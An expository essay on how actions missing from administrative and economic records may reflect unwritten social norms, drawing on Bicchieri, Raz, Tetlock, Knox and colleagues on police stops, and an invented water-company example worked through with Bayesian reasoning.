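# Unrecorded actions in administrative and economic records as traces of tacit social norms

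## What is an unrecorded action, and why might it be missing?

An unrecorded action is something that people in an office, firm or market could have done but that never appears in the record of what they did. Researchers, and increasingly computer programs, learn from the records of tax offices, courts, banks, hospitals and shops, mostly by studying which actions people took and how they turned out. The missing actions can matter too, because people sometimes avoid doing something that everybody around them would find unacceptable. If nobody ever wrote down the rule against it, the action's absence may be the main trace of that rule in the data.

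Chile's 1980 constitution gave the president very large powers, yet the presidents of the 1990s consistently left much of that power unused, as Helmke and Levitsky (2003) recount in *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics*. The political scientist Peter Siavelis attributed this to a network of unwritten arrangements that encouraged presidents to consult others and share power. He may well be right, but a list of presidential acts alone would fit other explanations equally well, such as that presidents expected to lose more than they gained by using their powers. Choosing between these explanations requires other evidence.

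### What a record holds and what it leaves out

A record is a stored list of decisions. An entry usually has a case (the person or matter, with the circumstances) and an action, and often an outcome. A lender's entry might hold an applicant's income and credit history, the interest rate the lender offered, and whether the applicant took the loan.

The entry for a loan normally omits the other options the lender considered and the reasons for rejecting them. A loan officer who offered 7 per cent may have thought hard about 5 and 9 or typed 7 out of habit, but the entry would be the same in both cases.

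Economists call this the problem of consideration sets, meaning the options a person weighs before choosing. Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, give the example of a new fuel-efficient car that sells badly. Buyers may care little about fuel efficiency, or they may never have heard of the model. Sales figures alone do not show which cars each buyer considered, and school enrolments and hotel bookings have the same limitation.

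Some records do show which options were considered and rejected. British government departments that propose new regulations write an "options assessment". Under the official *Template for options assessment*, they should explain why they discarded options along the way. The Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC), which reviews these assessments, noted in its opinion on the *Duty to inform workers of right to join a union* that the department had set out two ways of delivering the information and three possible frequencies that it considered but left out of its consultation.

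RPC's *Options* (2020), a guide for departments, warns that an assessment with an inappropriate range of options is very likely to be unfit for purpose. But a list of discarded options contains only what an official was willing to write down, so even the long list omits ideas that no civil servant would consider proposing.

### Gaps, norms and habits

An *open option* is an action that the decision-maker could physically have taken in a given case, whether or not anyone thought of it. A *gap* is an open option that never, or almost never, appears in the record. The *support* for a given kind of case is the set of actions that the record contains for it.

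Statisticians use "support" a little differently. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, a paper on medical data, defines it as the values or combinations that have a non-zero probability of occurring, whether or not they appear in the data. By this definition, an action can belong to the support and still be missing from a particular file by chance, which is more likely when the file is small or the relevant kind of case is rare.

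A *social norm* is a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it and to think they should too. This condenses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition in *The Rules We Live By*. She counts a rule as a social norm in a population if enough people know that it exists and applies to the situation, and prefer to obey it if they believe that enough others obey it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to obey it (a normative expectation). Some people prefer to obey only if they also believe that those others may punish them for disobeying.

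In a queue, for example, most people wait their turn because everyone else is waiting and would be annoyed at a queue-jumper. If the whole crowd started pushing, many of the same people would push too. They do prefer to queue, but that preference depends on what they believe about the others.

Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist even when no one is currently following it, because people may be ready to follow it but doubt that others will. Bicchieri also expects some cheating wherever a norm conflicts with self-interest. The definition of a gap therefore says "almost never", since a few entries recording the action do not rule out a norm.

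A *tacit norm* is a social norm that is not written down in the rules governing the decision. Helmke and Levitsky study something similar, informal institutions, which are shared rules, usually unwritten, that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels. They use an example from Daniel Brinks to distinguish these rules from other regular behaviour. People take off their coats in restaurants because the room is warm, but they take off their hats in church because there is a rule.

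Toothbrushing is another pattern without a norm behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) points out that people would go on brushing whether or not they expected others to do so. An employee whose firm pays by seniority, by comparison, would not even ask for a salary in proportion to her education. In both cases, we need to know what the person would do if her beliefs about other people changed, which a list of past behaviour does not show.

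Scholars disagree about whether a norm needs punishment behind it. Helmke and Levitsky say that breaking an informal institution must bring some external sanction, while Bicchieri allows for norms that nobody enforces. Requiring a sanction helps separate rules from habits, but the requirement is hard to apply to a gap in the record. If everyone obeys a rule, there are no punishments to record, so an investigator would have to ask people what would happen to someone who broke it.

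An *unacceptable option* is one that a norm rules out, regardless of what it would yield on the recorded measure. A *low-value option* is one that people passed over because they expected it to yield less than the alternatives. Confusing the two causes most of the later errors.

### Seven reasons for a blank

Suppose an action is missing from a record. There are at least seven possible reasons, and ordinary life supplies an example of each.

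An action may be missing from a record because people consider it unacceptable. A family's bank statements contain no payments to a grandmother for her Sunday lunches. She could use the money and the family could spare it, but paying her would be an insult.

An action may be missing from a record because it has little value to the person who could take it. A commuter's travel card has no journeys on the bus that takes ninety minutes because the train takes twenty, though nobody would think less of her for taking the bus.

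It may be illegal, or people may fear the consequences. A corner shop's till roll has no beer sales before the hour that its licence allows. The owner would gladly sell and the customers would gladly buy, but he does not want the fine. (Law and norm often overlap, of course, so finding a law does not show that there is no norm.)

An action may be missing from a record because it was impossible. A library's lending list has no loans at three in the morning because the building is shut. Strictly speaking, this is not a gap, since nobody could have borrowed a book then. But someone who has only the list cannot tell that the library was shut, so impossibility is one of the explanations to check.

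An action may be missing from the records because nobody thought of it. For example, a household might buy eggs, potatoes and onions every week for years and never make a Spanish omelette because no one there has heard of one.

An action may be missing from a record because no occasion for it arose. An office first-aid book may have no entry for burns because nobody there has been burnt. People can also prevent occasions from arising. Bicchieri retells Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, a starving group of hunter-gatherers with strong norms of sharing and returning favours. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed something for it, and they hunted alone so as not to have to share. A log of gifts among the Ik would be nearly empty, and a reader might wrongly guess that they had a rule against giving, because the log wouldn't show that they were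 avoiding situations in which they would have to give.

Finally, people may have taken the action without recording it. For example, a babysitter's note might list dinner, bath and bedtime but leave out the extra hour of cartoons. Norms can explain this too, since people who break a rule in private often still support it in public. The omission would then be a trace of a norm that people break in secret.

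A blank looks the same in all seven cases. Bicchieri points out that we cannot tell whether a prohibition or something else explains an absence without looking into what people believe and expect.

Bhattacharya and Martin prove a version of this for consumer choice. For any population in which some buyers never consider certain products, there is a hypothetical population that considers every product and buys in exactly the same way at all the relevant prices and incomes. Buyers in the hypothetical population rank the overlooked products below the ones the original buyers considered. The proof assumes that changes in price and income do not alter what each buyer considers. Under that assumption, purchases alone cannot show whether buyers never considered a product or considered it and liked it less.

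They conclude that an economist can work out how much a tax on these products would hurt consumers without knowing which population is the real one. So the cause of a blank does not always matter, but it does matter to someone deciding whether to start doing the unrecorded action.

Their result has an exception. If a subsidy were so large that almost everyone would prefer the product to all its rivals, anyone who still didn't buy it could not have been considering it. But this would not distinguish people who overlooked the product from people who refused on principle to consider it.

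*Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, distinguishes patients who cannot fall into a treatment group from patients who could have but happen not to appear in it. Under the guidelines it describes, people who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are not eligible for clot-dissolving drugs, so a hospital's data will show no late arrivals receiving them, however many patients come in. The distinction is useful for estimating a drug's effects but less helpful for finding norms, because a refusal shared by every doctor could keep a group just as empty as a guideline would, with no document to explain why.

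### A water company and its debtors

This example and its figures are invented. A municipal water company keeps a log of 10,000 cases in which a customer fell behind on the bill. Each entry records the customer's circumstances, what the staff did, and how much money the company recovered.

| Action | Cases in the log | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Send a reminder | 566 | 40 euros |
| Agree an instalment plan | 2,537 | 70 euros |
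| Restrict the water supply | 6,897 | 90 euros |
| Tell the debtor's employer | 0 | no figure |

The staff never told an employer about a debt. They could have done so only in the 400 cases where they knew who the employer was, so the total number of cases in the log overstates how often they had the option and didn't use it.

Any of the seven explanations could account for the lack of recorded contact with debtors' employers. The staff may think it shameful to expose a person's debts at work. They may expect it to bring in very little, since a debtor who loses her job over it is unlikely to pay faster. Privacy law may forbid it, or the staff may fear a lawsuit. The file may name the employer but give no way to reach anyone there, so staff could not really have made contact. The staff may never have thought of it. They may contact employers only after everything else has failed, and perhaps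 none of the 400 cases got that far. Or a clerk may have called an employer once or twice, but the form had no place to record it.

The staff restricted households' water thousands of times, so general gentleness does not explain why they never called a debtor's employer. A norm against such calls could explain it, but so could the calls' low value. If restricting the supply already brings in 90 euros on average, the staff may have seen no point in trying anything else. We can't use the averages to decide between these explanations, because they cover only the debtors for whom the staff chose each action and don't measure what a call to an employer would have recovered.

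The question becomes pressing when a program learns from such a log. In *offline reinforcement learning*, a program works out a decision rule from a fixed set of past decisions and outcomes, without trying anything new. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) applies the method to a lender's past pricing decisions, because trial and error on live customers could be costly for them and for the lender. The program may have to judge actions that nobody took, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the central danger of the approach. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, works through an example in which the value of a missing action comes from the method's settings and not from the data. A program that had only the water company's log, and euros recovered as its only measure of success, could assign a value to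 telling the employer, and would recommend the call if that value were above 90 euros. If the staff had been avoiding the call because they found it indecent, the program would be recommending the one thing they had all refused to do, and the log would contain no reason against it.

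## How much can silence in a record prove?

Historians face the same problem as the water company when a chronicle does not mention a battle and they have to decide whether there was one. Concluding that there wasn't is an *argument from silence*. Historians mostly consider such arguments weak, and a few reject them altogether, but many accept them under certain conditions.

In 1966, John Lange set out the usual conditions for inferring from a document's silence that an event did not happen. The document must survive, its author must have meant to list every event of that kind, and the event must be one the author would not have overlooked. The historians Martha Howell and Walter Prevenier add that the author must have been in a position to know about it. Lange thought the inference suggestive but never conclusive, even when his conditions were met.

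The Jerusalem and Babylonian Talmuds, two collections of Jewish law and commentary, mention each other's communities but not each other's texts. Louis Jacobs, a scholar of Judaism, found it inconceivable that editors who had the other text would not have mentioned it, and most scholars believe that the two groups of editors worked independently. But the same reasoning can fail. Pliny the Younger's letters describe the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 in detail without mentioning that it destroyed Pompeii and Herculaneum.

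An office log meets some of these conditions better than Pliny's letters do. The form has a space for an action in every case, and the clerk who fills it in knows what she did, but it is less certain that she would write it down. People leave out what seems unimportant to them, as writers of the time did with Magna Carta, which they saw as one feudal document among several. People also leave out what could get them into trouble. Morocco set up a truth commission in 1999 to investigate torture and secret detention, and a lack of records of torture in the secret prisons does not prove that there was none.

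If these conditions hold, we may conclude that the water company's staff never told an employer about a debt, but we still don't know why. Silence is consistent with a tacit norm, since people rarely write down a rule they all take for granted, but it is also consistent with there being no rule at all. Some people nonetheless read it as a sign that everyone knew and accepted something, so nobody needed to mention it.

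### Putting a number on the blank

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, gives a way to measure how much a silence should count. To compare explanations A and B, we take the odds we gave them beforehand and multiply by how much likelier the silence is under A than under B:

odds after the silence = odds before × P(silence | A) ÷ P(silence | B)

P(silence | A) means the probability of finding no entry if A is true. Suppose nobody is harmed in a drug trial with thousands of patients. A harmful drug would probably have hurt someone, so the result is good evidence that the drug is safe. The same result in a trial with six patients is much weaker evidence, because a harmful drug could easily have hurt none of them. If silence is equally likely under two explanations, it doesn't change their relative odds.

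Suppose the water company's staff could have called the employer in all 400 cases where they knew who it was. Suppose also that staff with no norm against calling, and nothing else stopping them, would have called in 1 per cent of those cases. The chance of a record with no calls would then be 0.99^400, or about 1.8 per cent, so a blank would be surprising. With only 50 such cases, the chance would be 0.99^50, or about 60 per cent, so we would expect a blank even from staff who had nothing against calling.

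So 400 blank cases are good evidence that something stopped the staff. To work out what, we need to list the possible obstacles and judge how plausible each one was before we looked at the log. The starting figures, like the rest of the example, are invented.

| Explanation | Before looking | Chance of a blank in 400 cases | After 400 blank cases | After 50 blank cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A norm against calling | 30% | 100% | 37% | 33% |
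| A legal ban | 20% | 100% | 25% | 22% |
| Nobody thought of it | 20% | 100% | 25% | 22% |
| Staff called but did not log it | 10% | 100% | 12% | 11% |
| No obstacle | 20% | 1.8% | 0.4% | 13% |

The blank all but rules out "no obstacle", but it raises the probability of the norm only from 30 to about 37 per cent. We would expect the same blank under every one of the obstacles, so their probabilities rise in proportion, and the norm remains one and a half times as likely as the legal ban. Even a log of four million cases could not raise the norm's probability above 37.5 per cent, which is its starting probability divided by that of all the obstacles combined (0.30 ÷ 0.80).

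The result also depends on the assumption that staff who think a call is usually a waste of time will still make one in 1 per cent of cases, because clerks and debtors differ. If they would make one in only 1 case in 10,000, the chance of finding no calls in 400 cases would be 96 per cent, and low value would explain the silence about as well as a norm would. Anyone who relies on the 1 per cent figure should be able to defend it, ideally with data from a similar company whose staff do make such calls.

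Multiplying 0.99 by itself 400 times also assumes that staff decide each case afresh, which offices seldom do. Suppose four clerks handled all the cases, and each settled on a routine in the first week, with a 1 per cent chance that it included calling employers. The chance of a blank is then 0.99^4, again about 96 per cent, because the clerks made only four decisions across the 400 cases.

A completely blank record can count slightly against a norm, because people usually break norms occasionally. If staff would break this one in one case in a thousand, the chance of a blank record under the norm falls to 67 per cent. If the other obstacles would have stopped every logged call even without the norm, the probability that the norm exists falls to about 29 per cent, slightly below its starting value.

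### Missing at random and missing for a reason

Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. Data are *missing completely at random* if the blanks are unrelated to anything about the case, as when someone spills coffee on a pile of forms. They are *missing at random*, a confusing name, if the chance of a blank depends only on recorded information. They are *missing not at random* if it depends on the missing value itself, even after we account for that information.

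Suppose the water company's clerks often forget to enter the sum recovered on Mondays, when they are busy. The log has the date, so an analyst can give extra weight to the Mondays the clerks did fill in. But if they skip the sum whenever it is embarrassingly small, the average of the remaining entries is too high for every day of the week, and weighting by date won't correct this.

Pollsters have the same problem when people's willingness to answer depends on what their answer would be. In *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments*, Bailey (2025) notes that conventional weighting does not address this. His remedy requires researchers to randomly vary something that affects whether people respond but not what they think, such as how persistently interviewers contact them. If the average answer shifts as more people respond, those who stayed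 silent probably held different views from those who answered.

Assuming that values are "missing at random" does little to help an analyst interpret a gap. Analysts estimate a missing value from similar cases in which the value is present. None of the 10,000 cases in the water company's log records the result of telling the employer, so an analyst has no cases from which to estimate it.

Legislatures provide an example of both kinds of blank. Political scientists estimate politicians' positions from roll-call votes, which record how each member voted, but members often don't vote. Fortunato and Provins report in *Compensation, Opportunity, and Information* (2017) that members of the Alabama House took no position on over 24 per cent of roll calls in the 1999–2000 session, while members in Wisconsin voted on over 99 per cent.

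Rosas and Shomer point out in *Models of nonresponse in legislative politics* that the usual methods treat legislators' absences from votes as ignorable, meaning that an analyst can leave them out without distorting the results. That may be reasonable when legislators are ill or stuck in traffic, but it is less so when a legislator stays away to avoid choosing between party leaders who want a yes and voters who want a no.

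Rosas, Shomer and Haptonstahl (2015), in *No News Is News*, built a model that jointly estimates whether and how legislators vote when they are caught between competing bosses. In simulated and real data, it usefully improved on models that assume missing votes are random. But Rosas and colleagues warn that analysts cannot use goodness of fit to decide whether to model absences this way, and need a theory of why legislators stay away. *Compensation, Opportunity, and Information* offers a more mundane explanation than divided loyalty, based on legislators' pay, their chances of working elsewhere, and the information they have about the bills.

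Sometimes a whole vote is missing from the record, because many legislatures decide only a minority of questions by roll call. *Off the Record* examines a full year of European Parliament votes to see how badly the recorded ones misrepresent the rest. Theories of why politicians ask for roll calls imply that recorded votes will differ from the others in the very characteristics scholars most want to study. For example, if a party's members never rebel in recorded votes, the reason may be that their leaders asked for roll calls only when they were sure of winning.

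### Police files that begin with a stop

Some gaps arise because an office opens a file only after someone has acted. Police officers see people all day and let most of them walk on, but a database of police stops has no entry for the people they let pass.

*Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* (Knox, Lowe and Mummolo, 2020) shows how the lack of records on people officers chose not to stop affects estimates of discrimination. Researchers had usually compared how often officers used force against the minority and white civilians they stopped, adjusting for the circumstances. But if officers stop white people only for serious crimes such as assault, and stop everyone else for almost anything, the white people they stop will be more dangerous on average, and officers will use force on a larger share of them. A researcher could conclude from these figures that the police discriminate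 against white people.

The authors divide encounters by what the officer would have done with a person of another race. In some encounters, the officer would stop anyone. In "racial stops", the officer stops a minority civilian but would have let a white one pass. A white person in that situation would have faced no force at all, yet the usual comparison assumes that he would have faced as much as the white people whom officers did stop. For minority civilians who were stopped, the correction is simple:

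effect of race = raw difference + ρ × rate of force in recorded stops of white people

Here ρ is the share of recorded minority stops that were racial stops. In a hypothetical example, officers use force in 22 per cent of minority stops and 20 per cent of white stops, a raw difference of 2 percentage points. If ρ is 0.32, the correction adds 6.4 points, and the effect is 8.4 points, more than four times the raw difference.

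Any value of ρ from zero to just under one could have produced the data in the police files, so Knox and colleagues had to use earlier studies to estimate it. By their calculations, an analysis by Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, which compared stops with previous arrests, implied that 32 per cent of stops of black civilians were racial stops. Another by Goel, Rao and Shroff, which compared how often stops turned up evidence of a crime, implied at least 34 per cent.

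They then reanalysed about 5 million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013. The usual method suggested that about 10 per cent of the uses of force against black and Hispanic civilians were discriminatory, while the corrected figure was 39 per cent. For handcuffing, the estimate rose from 10,000 people to about 56,000. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026), in *Corrigendum*, later reported that a coding error had used 0.35 instead of 0.32 in some of the calculations for black civilians. Correcting it changed the numbers slightly but not the conclusions.

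The corrected figures rest on four assumptions:

- Officers report every use of force.
- They never stop a white person where they would have let a minority civilian go.
- They are at least as likely to use force in the stops they would make regardless of race as in racial stops.
- Once we account for the recorded circumstances, officers meet minority and white civilians in equivalent situations.

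Nobody can check the last one without data on people the police did not stop. Gaebler and five co-authors argued in 2020 that concerns about this kind of bias "may be misplaced", because they had found a condition under which the usual comparison is unbiased. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020) that this condition was too delicate to rely on. When the condition fails in one direction, the bias can even reverse, so that the comparison overstates one type of discrimination while understating another by more. I therefore trust the general warning about police files more than the exact figure of 39 per cent.

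Researchers could learn more from better data than from better formulas. Highway cameras photograph every passing car, including those the police don't stop, and researchers could match the number plates to records of stops. Knox and colleagues show that, if their other assumptions hold, counts of all encounters with minority and white people in each type of situation are enough to estimate the average effect of race across all encounters. The water company's 400 open cases serve the same purpose, since we can infer little from a blank without knowing how many chances there were to fill it.

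### Actions logged under another name

People may also do one thing and log another. A nurse might give a patient fluid and enter it hours later, or a clerk might phone an employer and tick "reminder". In *Learning from the Unseen*, Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026) study how to judge a decision rule from records like these, where the true action is hidden and only an unreliable label is recorded.

The method infers which treatment a patient received mainly from her condition at the next check, which depends on the actual treatment, whatever the chart says. It starts with a guess at the probability that each action lay behind each entry. It uses those guesses to estimate how often the entries are wrong and how each action affects the patient. It then uses the estimates to improve the guesses, and repeats the process until both settle.

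In simulations where 5 to 30 per cent of the labels were wrong, five standard methods that treated the labels as correct gave biased answers, while the new method's answers stayed close to the truth. Bian and colleagues also applied the new method to 500 intensive-care stays by patients with sepsis, each with 20 decisions about whether to give intravenous fluid. The method ranked always giving fluid above both never giving it and a rule based on the severity of organ failure, while a standard method could not clearly separate the three. Nobody knows the right answer for these patients, so the comparison only shows that hidden actions can change a conclusion.

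The method needs several assumptions, and a norm can undermine most of them. In similar cases, staff must sometimes have taken each action that the new rule would take, so the method can recover mislabelled calls to employers but can't estimate the value of calls that nobody made. The true action must also affect the label, the outcome and what happens next. If the company's form has no box for employer calls and staff tick "reminder" whether they called the employer or sent a letter, the label doesn't help show which they did.

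Finally, for a given situation and true action, the label must not depend on the outcome. A clerk who disguises a call only after the debtor complains would break this assumption. People have most reason to disguise shameful actions, which are the ones an investigator would most like to know about.

### Evidence from outside the record

To find out whether a norm caused a gap in a record, an investigator has to look for evidence they would expect if it did, but not if something else did.

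One way to test for a social norm is to change who can see the choice. Norms depend on what people think others expect, so if a norm stops staff from calling employers, some should start calling when nobody else will find out. Privacy should make no difference if they think the calls are worthless or have never thought of making them. Economists have used this idea in a wage experiment. The test doesn't separate norms from laws very well, since people also break laws when nobody is watching. It can also miss a norm, because someone who has come to believe in one may follow it even alone.

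The company could also increase the amount of money at stake. A clerk who ignores an option worth 20 euros should take it when it is worth 20,000, unless something besides its low value is stopping her. Most norms give way when the sum is large enough, so the useful measurement is the sum at which clerks start to act. But large sums also make people search harder for ideas, so a sudden change could come from somebody thinking of the call for the first time.

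Minutes and drafts can show whether anyone had considered an unrecorded action. If a manager proposed phoning employers in 2019 and a colleague crossed the proposal out of the draft policy, we know that staff had thought of it, and a note in the margin may explain why it was rejected. Phone bills can show whether staff made calls they didn't log. But drafts, like the British options assessments, omit whatever nobody would propose, so an action's absence from them proves little.

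Excuses often reveal more about a norm than the decisions themselves do. If a clerk rings a debtor's workplace by mistake and hurries to explain that she thought it was his home number, she seems to think the call needs an excuse. She would have no reason to apologise if calling him at work merely brought in less money. Sanctions are also useful evidence, especially when they come from colleagues who stop inviting her to lunch, since a fine from a regulator would point to a law. Courts look for similar signs when they ask whether states refrained from an act out of duty or for convenience.

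The most informative evidence may be how colleagues react when someone first takes the option openly. If they ask why they never thought of it and begin to copy her, they had probably overlooked it. If they are indifferent, the option probably had little value. If they are appalled, there was probably a norm against it, although they may only be reacting to a bad result, such as a debtor losing his job. Such cases are rare, and they can change the norm they reveal. Staff who all obeyed because each thought the others cared may stop obeying once they see that nobody minds.

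In the water company example, the probability of a norm was 37 per cent after 400 blank cases. It rises to 50 per cent if a lawyer confirms that no law forbids the calls, then to 74 per cent if the minutes show that staff had considered the idea, and to 99 per cent if the phone bills rule out unlogged calls. But that last figure assumes that the list of explanations was complete. If we had left out the possibility that staff thought the calls worthless in every case, and we now consider it as plausible as the norm was at the start, the probability of a norm falls to about 50 per cent. It will stay there until someone raises the stakes or asks the staff.

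## Do people reject unacceptable options, or never weigh them at all?

Suppose the water company's staff do have a norm against telling employers about debts. A clerk might consider calling an employer, estimate that the call would bring in 150 euros, imagine what her colleagues would say, and decide against it. On this *weighing account*, she compares the option with the others and rejects it because it has a large drawback, such as shame. Alternatively, the clerk might never compare the call with anything, however much money it would bring in. On this *exclusion account*, the norm removes the option before she starts weighing.

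The log contains no calls whether the clerk rejects the idea of calling or never considers it. If she considers a call and decides against it, she may mention this to a colleague or leave a note in a draft. If the norm keeps her from considering a call at all, there is no rejection to record, and an investigator could search every file and find nothing even though the norm was fully effective.

### Reasons for ignoring other reasons

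The philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of exclusion in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). He distinguished ordinary reasons for doing something from reasons about which reasons to act on. An *exclusionary reason* is of the second kind, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, Ann comes home exhausted, and a friend urges her to make an investment that she must decide on that night. She refuses to decide because she knows she makes mistakes when she is tired and so won't act on her own view of the investment's merits, not because she has concluded that it is bad.

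Ann's tiredness has no bearing on whether the investment is good, so it doesn't belong on a list of pros and cons. In another of Raz's examples, Colin promises his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when deciding about the boy's education. If one school would be more convenient for Colin, the promise excludes that convenience from his decision rather than outweighing it.

A norm against shaming debtors at work could resemble Colin's promise. The clerk would not treat the money as a reason to call, so 15,000 euros would make her no more likely to call than 150 euros would.

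Raz's reasons, though, exclude only acting on a consideration, not thinking about it. Ann could read the whole prospectus out of curiosity and still refuse to decide. An option that people exclude in this sense may leave plenty of traces, such as a manager's note reading "we don't do that here". The exclusion is more thorough when the option never comes to mind, and only then would there be no rejection for an investigator to find. *If Veganism Is Not a Choice*, a philosophical article on animal ethics, describes vegans to whom buying animal products does not occur. It contrasts this with a moral choice, in which they would consider the products and then reject them.

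### The last apple in the basket

The economist Amartya Sen used the example of a polite dinner guest to show how a norm can change what someone chooses. The guest takes an apple if two are left in the fruit basket, but takes nothing if only one is left.

Economists often describe a person's choices with a fixed ranking, from which she picks the highest option available. No fixed ranking of the fruit fits this guest. Call the apples A and B:

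- With only A in the basket, she takes nothing, so "nothing" must rank above A.
- With A and B in the basket, she takes A, so A must rank above "nothing".

She cannot rank A above "nothing" and also rank "nothing" above A. Ranking them equally would not explain her choices either, because she would then have no reason to leave the last apple every time. If her ranking is fixed, adding B could lead her to take B, but it could not make her switch from nothing to A.

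Yet her behaviour is easy to describe in two steps. First she rules out taking the last of anything, then picks her favourite from what remains. She prefers any apple to nothing, so she takes one whenever the rule allows it.

If the host listed what each guest ate, nobody could spot her rule from the list unless it also gave the number of apples in the basket.

Even then, a choice that depends on the menu need not involve a norm. In an example from Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner passes over the steak until he learns that the restaurant also serves frogs' legs, which he takes as a sign of a good kitchen. He then orders the steak. His choice changes because he has learnt something about the food, whereas Sen's guest already knew what the apple tasted like.

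### When hesitating is the offence

Psychologists have studied cases in which people object to the weighing itself. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock) reports that people who are asked to put a price on their children find the question morally offensive, not just confusing. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) explains this with another idea from Raz. Part of being a friend is refusing to put a price on the friendship, so someone who works out the price has already stopped acting as a friend.

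They call a value *sacred* if a community treats it as infinitely important, and a *taboo trade-off* exchanges something sacred for something ordinary, usually money. In their first experiment, 127 students from campus political groups, ranging from libertarian to Marxist, rated five routine purchases, such as food and house cleaning, and nine taboo ones, such as votes, organs and adoption rights for orphans. Outrage averaged 2.68 on a seven-point scale for the routine purchases and 4.48 for the taboo ones. The libertarians were hardly annoyed by either, so a trade that one group finds unthinkable can be ordinary to another.

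The researchers also asked the students whether they would help to fight a fictitious proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights. Half answered before they saw the list of taboo purchases and half afterwards. Those who answered afterwards were more willing to help, averaging 5.68 compared with 4.35 among liberals and 5.46 compared with 4.48 among conservatives. Tetlock and colleagues had predicted that merely thinking about a taboo trade-off would make people feel tainted and want to reaffirm their values. They admit that the list may instead have made the threat of baby auctions seem more real.

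The second experiment tested the effect of hesitation directly. Its 228 participants each read about Robert, a hospital manager. In some versions, he could pay a million dollars for a liver transplant to save Johnny, aged five, or spend the money on other hospital needs. In others, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys to save. The researchers call this a *tragic trade-off* because both sides are sacred. The versions also varied whether Robert found the decision easy and made it quickly, or found it hard and thought about it for a long time.

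| Robert's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
|---|---|---|
| Save Johnny and spend the million | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keep the million for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Save one of two dying boys | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Robert saved Johnny in both cells of the top row, but people were much angrier with him if he had thought hard about it first. When there were two boys and one liver, they preferred him to take his time, so their anger wasn't simply a dislike of slow managers.

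So people expect each other to exclude some options without weighing them, but that doesn't show whether they do so themselves. A real manager in Robert's position would have good reason to weigh the money privately and then claim he had never considered it.

### Immoral acts that seem impossible

In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, Phillips and Cushman (2017) looked for evidence that people exclude some options from their thinking. Participants read short stories about someone with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether that person could take various actions. The actions were ordinary (hailing a taxi), physically impossible (levitating to the airport), immoral (hijacking a car), or irrational (trading the car for a ride).

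In the experiment described in *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible* (Phillips, 2017), half the participants had 1.5 seconds to judge whether each action was possible, and the others had time to reflect. Time pressure made no real difference to judgements of ordinary actions. But rushed participants called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40 per cent of the time, while those who reflected rarely did. Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) puts the figures for immoral actions at up to half for the rushed group and a quarter for the other, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Watkins and Brandt (2019) replicated the effect in *The moral landscape of war*, a registered report, which means reviewers approved the methods before the researchers collected the data.

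In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, 192 people judged 240 actions, and time pressure again made them more likely to call immoral ones impossible. But it made them *less* likely to call physically impossible actions impossible, which doesn't fit a general tendency to say "no" when rushed. Their quick judgements of what was possible also matched other participants' moral judgements better than slow ones did, whereas random answering should have made the match worse.

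The ambiguity of "could" is a more awkward problem. "I could not leave the room" may mean that someone locked the door or that I was on duty. Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, note that adults call immoral actions impossible more than 25 per cent of the time even when they deliberate. Some adults may therefore interpret a question about what is possible as one about what is allowed.

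Because children might hear "could someone" as a question about permission, Pabla and colleagues used two wordings when they asked 159 children aged four to seven about events such as cheating in a game. Some children heard "could someone" do it, and others heard "has someone ever" done it, which cannot be a question about permission. Children often said "no" to the immoral events under both wordings, so the researchers interpret these answers literally. The result does not settle the question for adults, who know that people cheat.

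The effect, if real, is modest. Adults given 1.5 seconds to answer still called most of the immoral actions possible, and the company's clerks had years to think of calling an employer. Participants also judged actions that the researchers suggested, rather than having to think of options themselves.

Earlier we treated "nobody thought of it" as a rival to the norm explanation, but given these experiments, a norm may be the reason nobody thought of it. Minutes that never mention calls to employers are therefore weaker evidence against a norm than they might seem. They aren't good evidence for one either, because rushed participants also dismissed irrational actions. In *How we know what not to think*, a review of research, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) conclude that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. So a clerk could overlook a call because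 it was shameful or because it was a waste of time.

The influence may also run the other way, from improbability to moral judgment. In *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, a separate group of people judged whether the 240 actions were morally permissible. When rushed, they more often said "no" to actions that were merely improbable. In one story, a mother had baked a cake with nuts for a class that included an allergic child, and one improbable action was discovering a nut-free cake in the house. If unusual things seem slightly wrong at first glance, a gap that began as an accident could help create a norm.

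### Missing trades with willing parties

Sometimes the people who could take an action do not object to it, but others do. Roth recounts in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* that California's voters banned restaurants from selling horse meat in 1998. The measure passed by 60 per cent to 40, with more than 4.6 million votes in favour. Many Californians did not want to eat horse and also found it repugnant for anyone else to eat it.

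Roth, an economist, calls a transaction *repugnant* when the buyer and seller are willing but third parties disapprove and want to stop it. A California restaurant's accounts will show no sales of horse steak, even if the chef would cook it and some customers would order it.

This example also shows that both accounts can be true of the same gap, so we have to specify whose thinking we are asking about. A chef willing to serve horse may weigh the profit against the fine, while a voter who supported the ban may never have thought of horses as food.

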